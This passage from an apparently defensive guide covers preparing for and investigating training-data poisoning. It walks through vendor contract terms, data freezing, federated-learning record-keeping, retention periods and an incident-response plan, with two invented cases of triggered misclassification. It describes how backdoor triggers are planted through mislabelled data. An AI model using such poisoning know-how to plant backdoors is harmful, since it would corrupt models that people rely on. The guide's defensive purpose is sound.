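| **Named subcontractors** | EU: the data's origin and how the supplier labelled and cleaned it. Australia: an optional regular report on sources, collection dates and custody | The name of every firm that collected, labelled or resold the data, and which items it handled | Official for the names, inferred for the items |
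| **Retained originals** | Both: the most recent version of the supplier's datasets, unless the parties agree otherwise | The items as they were before labelling, and every version delivered | Inferred |
| **Notice of incidents** | EU: a procedure for reporting serious incidents. Australia: immediate notice | Notice of suspected problems too, including those at subcontractors | Official |
| **Audit rights** | EU: one audit a year or after a substantial change, with staff interviews and site visits. Australia: access to premises and records after reasonable notice | An extra audit after an incident, which also covers subcontractors | Official, except for the extra audit |
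| **Help with an investigation** | EU: an optional duty to explain how the system produced a particular output. Australia: a duty to follow the buyer's reasonable directions after an incident | Deadlines for handing over logs and originals, and a rule on who pays | Official in outline, inferred in detail |

The right to the "most recent version" is the weakest point for an investigator. If a company trains on a dataset in March and asks for it again in December, the vendor may have removed the poison by then, perhaps during routine cleaning. The December version would then make the vendor look innocent.

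The Australian template has two sets of AI clauses. The set for off-the-shelf systems requires the seller to report suspected incidents, while the set for custom-built systems mentions only incidents that have occurred and hazards that exist. A data buyer should ask for the off-the-shelf wording, because a vendor may suspect poisoning long before anyone can prove it. The template also requires the seller to give 90 days' notice before retraining a model on new data, which would help an investigator work out when a failure could have begun.

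Neither set of clauses deals directly with the cost of poisoned data. The EU indemnity covers claims by outsiders over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights. The Australian indemnity covers the buyer's own losses if the seller breaks the contract or is negligent. Its default limit of three times the contract price doesn't apply to breaches of security or data obligations. A vendor deceived by a subcontractor might not have broken the contract or been negligent, so the contract should say who pays in that case.

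The newest official terms, in a clause from the US General Services Administration, set firmer deadlines. Since 19 October 2026, the clause has applied to new contracts for language models that handle government data. Contractors must report relevant security incidents within 72 hours of discovery and give daily updates until they resolve them, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. But according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the requirements pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. A firm that labelled the model's training data before the government bought the model would normally fall outside them.

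Private buyers can consult SCL's *AI Clauses Project* (2023), a set of templates from a society of technology lawyers. It advises customers to consider the provenance of training data and to agree who is responsible for cleaning it. If the vendor and the buyer both clean the data, each should log what it removed or changed.

A small buyer may not get all of these terms, and audits are expensive. Under the EU clauses, the buyer always pays the auditor, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee unless the audit finds a breach. If a vendor will accept only two terms, the names of subcontractors and the retained originals are probably the most useful, because nobody can reconstruct either afterwards.

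### Between delivery and training

A buyer controls what happens after delivery and doesn't need the vendor's agreement for any of these steps:

1. **Quarantine the delivery (official).** Put it on an isolated system, calculate its hash and test a copy. Keeping the untouched delivery after the tests is inferred.
2. **Keep what the tests reject (inferred).** Despite official advice to discard suspicious data, the buyer can encrypt rejected items and keep them away from the training data. For illegal material, it should follow the law and record only what the law allows, such as the source.
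3. **Label every example with all its sources (inferred).** The label should include the vendor, the delivery and any subcontractor. When a program finds the same example in two deliveries and keeps one copy, that copy needs both labels.
4. **Freeze exactly what the model learned from (tested).** The tracing tools that did well on centrally held data all had the exact training examples. The frozen copy should hold the data after cleaning and merging, with the training program, settings and any ready-made model the company started from.
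5. **Keep a register of models (official).** The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a list of the versions that an organisation has tested and approved. Each entry should also give the hash of the frozen copy.
6. **Build a test set that no vendor supplied (official in part).** The Centre warns that comparisons are invalid if the reference data is poisoned too. Examples from the organisation's own business are the obvious choice.

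Storage is rarely a good reason to skip the frozen copy. At 5 kilobytes each, 400,000 documents take up 2 gigabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, even the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the Allen Institute for AI's largest model would take up only about 18 terabytes.

### What a federated network should agree

According to *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, any serious response to poisoning depends on evidence of who acted, what changed and when, in a form that others can verify. A network of hospitals can arrange most of this when a hospital joins, by checking that the hospital exists, recording who is responsible for its training computer, and giving it a key for signing its updates. The server operator shouldn't hold the only log, because an attacker may have taken over the server. Each hospital should also freeze its own training data, because nobody else can. These enrolment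 rules are inferred.

The members then have to choose how much the server can see.

| Choice | What an investigator can find out | Main drawback | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible updates** | Usually which clients caused a known failure | The server holds material that might expose patient data | Tested on small models |
| **Grouped updates** | Often which client, if only a few are malicious | Weaker privacy than one total, and more communication | Tested on wrong labels, not on triggers |
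| **Hidden updates with a length limit** | Perhaps when the model changed, but not who changed it | Finding the client requires retraining without each one in turn | The length check is tested |

Grouped updates are a reasonable compromise for a dozen hospitals. Phones are better off with hidden updates and a length limit.

The server can store only some rounds, but it should choose them at random, include some early ones and keep the choice secret. If the network uses grouped updates, the hospitals must send them in groups in every round. If they did so only when the server was storing the sums, a hospital poisoning the model would know which rounds to be careful in.

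No single party should be able to open the stored records. A simple rule would require any two of three key holders to agree. The key holders could be an outside auditor, a patients' representative and one hospital. A hospital under suspicion would lose its vote, and the key holders would act only after someone had shown that the failure was repeatable. Like the sealed updates, this rule is inferred.

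### Setting a date for deletion

Data-protection law prevents investigators from keeping all the personal data they might want. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation doesn't specify a number of years, so the organisation has to set a limit and justify it. The need to trace harmful contributions to a model that still diagnoses patients is a much better justification than the chance that the data might be useful one day, and it implies an end date, when the model is no longer used for diagnosis.

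| Record | Keep it until |
|---|---|
| **Frozen data, source labels and rejected items** | The organisation stops using the model and every model built from it |
| **Stored updates or group sums** | The network replaces the model, with a review every year |
| **Anything relevant to an open investigation** | The investigation and any dispute are over |

These periods are inferred. With so few documented incidents, nobody knows how long a backdoor usually goes unnoticed, and a lawyer may well want shorter periods for patient data. The network should treat stored updates as personal data unless it has good evidence that they reveal nothing about patients. The NSA and its partners similarly suggest that an AI system's output should generally have the same security classification as its input.

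They also recommend secure deletion methods such as cryptographic erase, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. This suits sealed updates, because the key holders can delete years of records by destroying a few keys.

Contracts can require deletion too early. By default, the Australian template requires the seller to destroy the buyer's datasets when the contract ends, and the US clause requires the same for government data. A buyer should get its own copy of the data before then, especially if it will keep using the model.

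### After a suspected poisoning

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to have a response plan for their AI supply chain. The following sequence could serve as a first draft.

1. **Limit the harm and preserve the evidence (official in part).** Copy the model, its logs and the inputs it got wrong, and suspend all scheduled deletion. Switching the model off isn't always safest. The Australian template requires a way to stop an AI system at once, but its clauses for custom-built systems also provide for cases in which stopping would cause worse, irreversible harm. A hospital could keep the model running and have a radiologist read every scan.
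2. **Confirm that the failure is repeatable (inferred).** Test matched pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected trigger.
3. **Rule out ordinary errors (tested in part).** Compare the model's hash with the register, then retrain on the frozen copy. If the failure returns, nobody needs to have tampered with the finished model. Poison Forensics and FLForensics both include checks that distinguished attacks from ordinary mistakes in experiments.
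4. **Narrow the search to a source (tested).** Search the data for the trigger first, because that is cheap. After that come the leave-one-source-out test and influence scores.
5. **Hear the accused party (inferred).** Show it the evidence, ask for its originals and give it time to answer. Before this, ask every supplier to preserve its records, without revealing the trigger, so that a guilty one doesn't know what to delete.
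6. **Repair the model (tested).** Retraining without the bad data is the most dependable method if the organisation can afford it.
7. **Retest (tested in part).** Use new inputs and several variations of the trigger, and check accuracy for each group of patients or customers.
8. **Notify others who used the same data (official in part).** Official guidance and contract terms cover reports from suppliers to their customers. A buyer should also warn the supplier, so that it can tell its other customers.

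The organisation can issue the warning in step 8 before the repair, as soon as step 4 produces a credible suspicion. The warning can describe the affected data without saying who is to blame. The organisation may also need to repeat the middle steps, as in the first of the two invented cases below.

### Four vendors and a forged invoice

A company trains a model to spot forged invoices, using 400,000 labelled examples from vendors P, Q, R and S. P, Q and R accepted the contract terms above. S, a reseller, refused them but charged less. The company tagged every example with all its sources, removed duplicates and froze the resulting dataset.

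Nine months later, a clerk notices that the model has approved three forgeries, all containing the words "paperless original". The company has a person check every approval, and it copies the evidence. It then tests the model on 100 forgeries from its own files. The model approves 4 of them unchanged and 96 with the phrase added. The company retrains the model three times on the frozen copy, and the new models approve 95, 97 and 96. The cause is therefore probably in the data or the training program.

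A search finds the phrase in 350 training examples, all of them forgeries that somebody labelled genuine. All 350 have R's label, and 90 also have P's. P explains that it bought those 90 from R, and R's invoices confirm this.

R's retained originals show that the 350 arrived from banks with the correct label. The labels changed at T, a labelling firm that R had named in the contract. T's log records all the changes under one worker's account, on two nights. But T keeps login addresses for only 30 days, so nobody can tell whether the worker or somebody with a stolen password made the changes.

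The company removes the 350 examples and retrains three times. The new models approve between 3 and 5 of the 100 forgeries with the phrase. But when the company tests variations, the models approve about 70 of the forgeries with the phrase in German. A second search finds 130 mislabelled forgeries with the German words, all from S. S bought them from a broker that has since closed, and it kept no originals. After three more training runs without these examples, neither version of the phrase works.

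| Question | Answer | Decision before training |
|---|---|---|
| Did the fault come from training? | Almost certainly | The company froze the data, program and settings |
| Which vendors delivered it? | R and S, with some of R's examples also coming through P | Merged examples kept all their labels; with only one label each, P might have looked like a separate source |
| Where did R's labels change? | At T | R had to name its subcontractors and keep its originals |
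| Who changed them? | Unknown | The contract set no retention period for T's login records |
| Where did S's labels change? | Unknown | The company accepted S's lower price without the terms |

The company repaired its model without finding the culprit. It can warn R, whose other customers may have the same 350 examples. It can also warn S, but it cannot reach anyone else who bought from the broker.

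### Twelve hospitals and a bright rectangle

The twelve hospitals from the pneumonia example chose grouped updates. The server arranges the hospitals in a grid of three rows and four columns, and adds each hospital's update to one sum for its row and another for its column, making seven sums in total. No combination of these sums reveals a single hospital's update, because every combination mixes updates from at least three hospitals. But if two hospitals in the same column told the server what they had sent, the server could work out the third hospital's update.

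Training takes 500 rounds, and the server stores the sums from 50 of them, chosen secretly at random. With 25 million parameters at four bytes each, one sum takes up 100 megabytes, so the total is

50 × 7 × 100 MB = 35 GB

When the radiologist reports the rectangles, the network has doctors check every scan the model labels healthy. It tests the model on 100 scans of patients known to have pneumonia. The model labels 8 of them healthy without a rectangle and 94 with one added. Two of the three key holders then agree to open the stored sums.

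The FLForensics influence score for a group of clients is the sum of their individual scores, provided nobody rescales their updates first, so the server can calculate it for a whole row or column. The table shows the results for a scan with the rectangle and the answer "healthy".

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Row score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | 0.04 |
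| **Row 2** | Hospital 5 | Hospital 6 | Hospital 7 | Hospital 8 | 0.31 |
| **Row 3** | Hospital 9 | Hospital 10 | Hospital 11 | Hospital 12 | 0.12 |
| **Column score** | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The rows and the columns both add up to 0.47, as they should. A mismatch could mean that a hospital sent a harmful update to one group and a clean one to the other.

Row 2 and column 3 have the highest scores, and they cross at hospital 7. Row 3 and column 2 also have raised scores, and they cross at hospital 10, the clinic that screens mostly healthy people. The server repeats the calculation with an image of random pixels. This time row 3 and column 2 score 0.13 and 0.14, while row 2 and column 3 score 0.04 each. Hospital 10 seems to push the model towards "healthy" whatever the image, while hospital 7 seems to do so only when the image contains a rectangle.

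Other combinations of hospitals could produce the same totals, so the network tests its suspicion by retraining twice, once without hospital 7 and once without hospital 10. The first model classifies 9 of the 100 scans with rectangles as healthy, and the second classifies 93 as healthy. Without the groups, the network might have needed up to twelve training runs.

Hospital 7 then searches its own frozen data and finds 640 scans with the rectangle. All came from one portable scanner, which the hospital uses for routine check-ups, and nearly all show healthy lungs. An outside engineer confirms that the scanner still stamps the rectangle on every image, so there was no attack. Hospital 7 crops the images, all twelve hospitals train a new model, and the network warns the manufacturer and other hospitals that use the scanner.

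| Question | Answer | Decision before training |
|---|---|---|
| Which hospital's data caused the fault? | Hospital 7's | The network stored row and column sums |
| Could the network read hospital 7's updates? | No | It never collected them separately |
| Was it an attack? | No | Hospital 7 had frozen its own data |

If hospital 7 had kept no copy, the network would have known where the fault came from but not what caused it, and might have expelled an honest hospital. The grouping would also have been much less useful if hospitals 1, 6 and 11 had all used the same scanner. Every row and three of the four columns would then have had high scores, leaving nine suspects.

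Nobody has tested influence scores on group sums like these. The arithmetic is sound, but real scores would be noisier, and a weak backdoor in one hospital's data could be masked by the data from the other members of its groups.

### The minimum for a small organisation

A company with no security team can take these measures with ordinary software:

- Keep every delivery untouched, with its hash, date and contract (official in part).
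- Add a source column to the data and keep it through merging (inferred).
- Save the exact training file, the settings and the finished model each time (tested).
- Ask vendors in writing to name their subcontractors, keep their originals and report suspected problems (official, except for the originals).
- Collect a few hundred test examples from the company's own work (official in part).
- Write one page that says who can stop the model, who suspends deletion and whom to call at each vendor (official in outline).

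A small clinic in a federated network should keep an unchanged copy of its own training data and ask the coordinator what the server stores. If the server stores only the total of all participants' updates, nobody will be able to rule out the clinic quickly as the cause of a failure.

With these measures, a company can usually confirm a known failure and, if its model takes little compute to retrain, find out which vendor delivered the data that caused it. It won't discover a backdoor that nobody has triggered. It can't examine the data a ready-made model was trained on, and it probably won't find a bias that another model passed on through harmless-looking text. It is also unlikely to learn who changed a label at a subcontractor's subcontractor, or whether that person did so deliberately.
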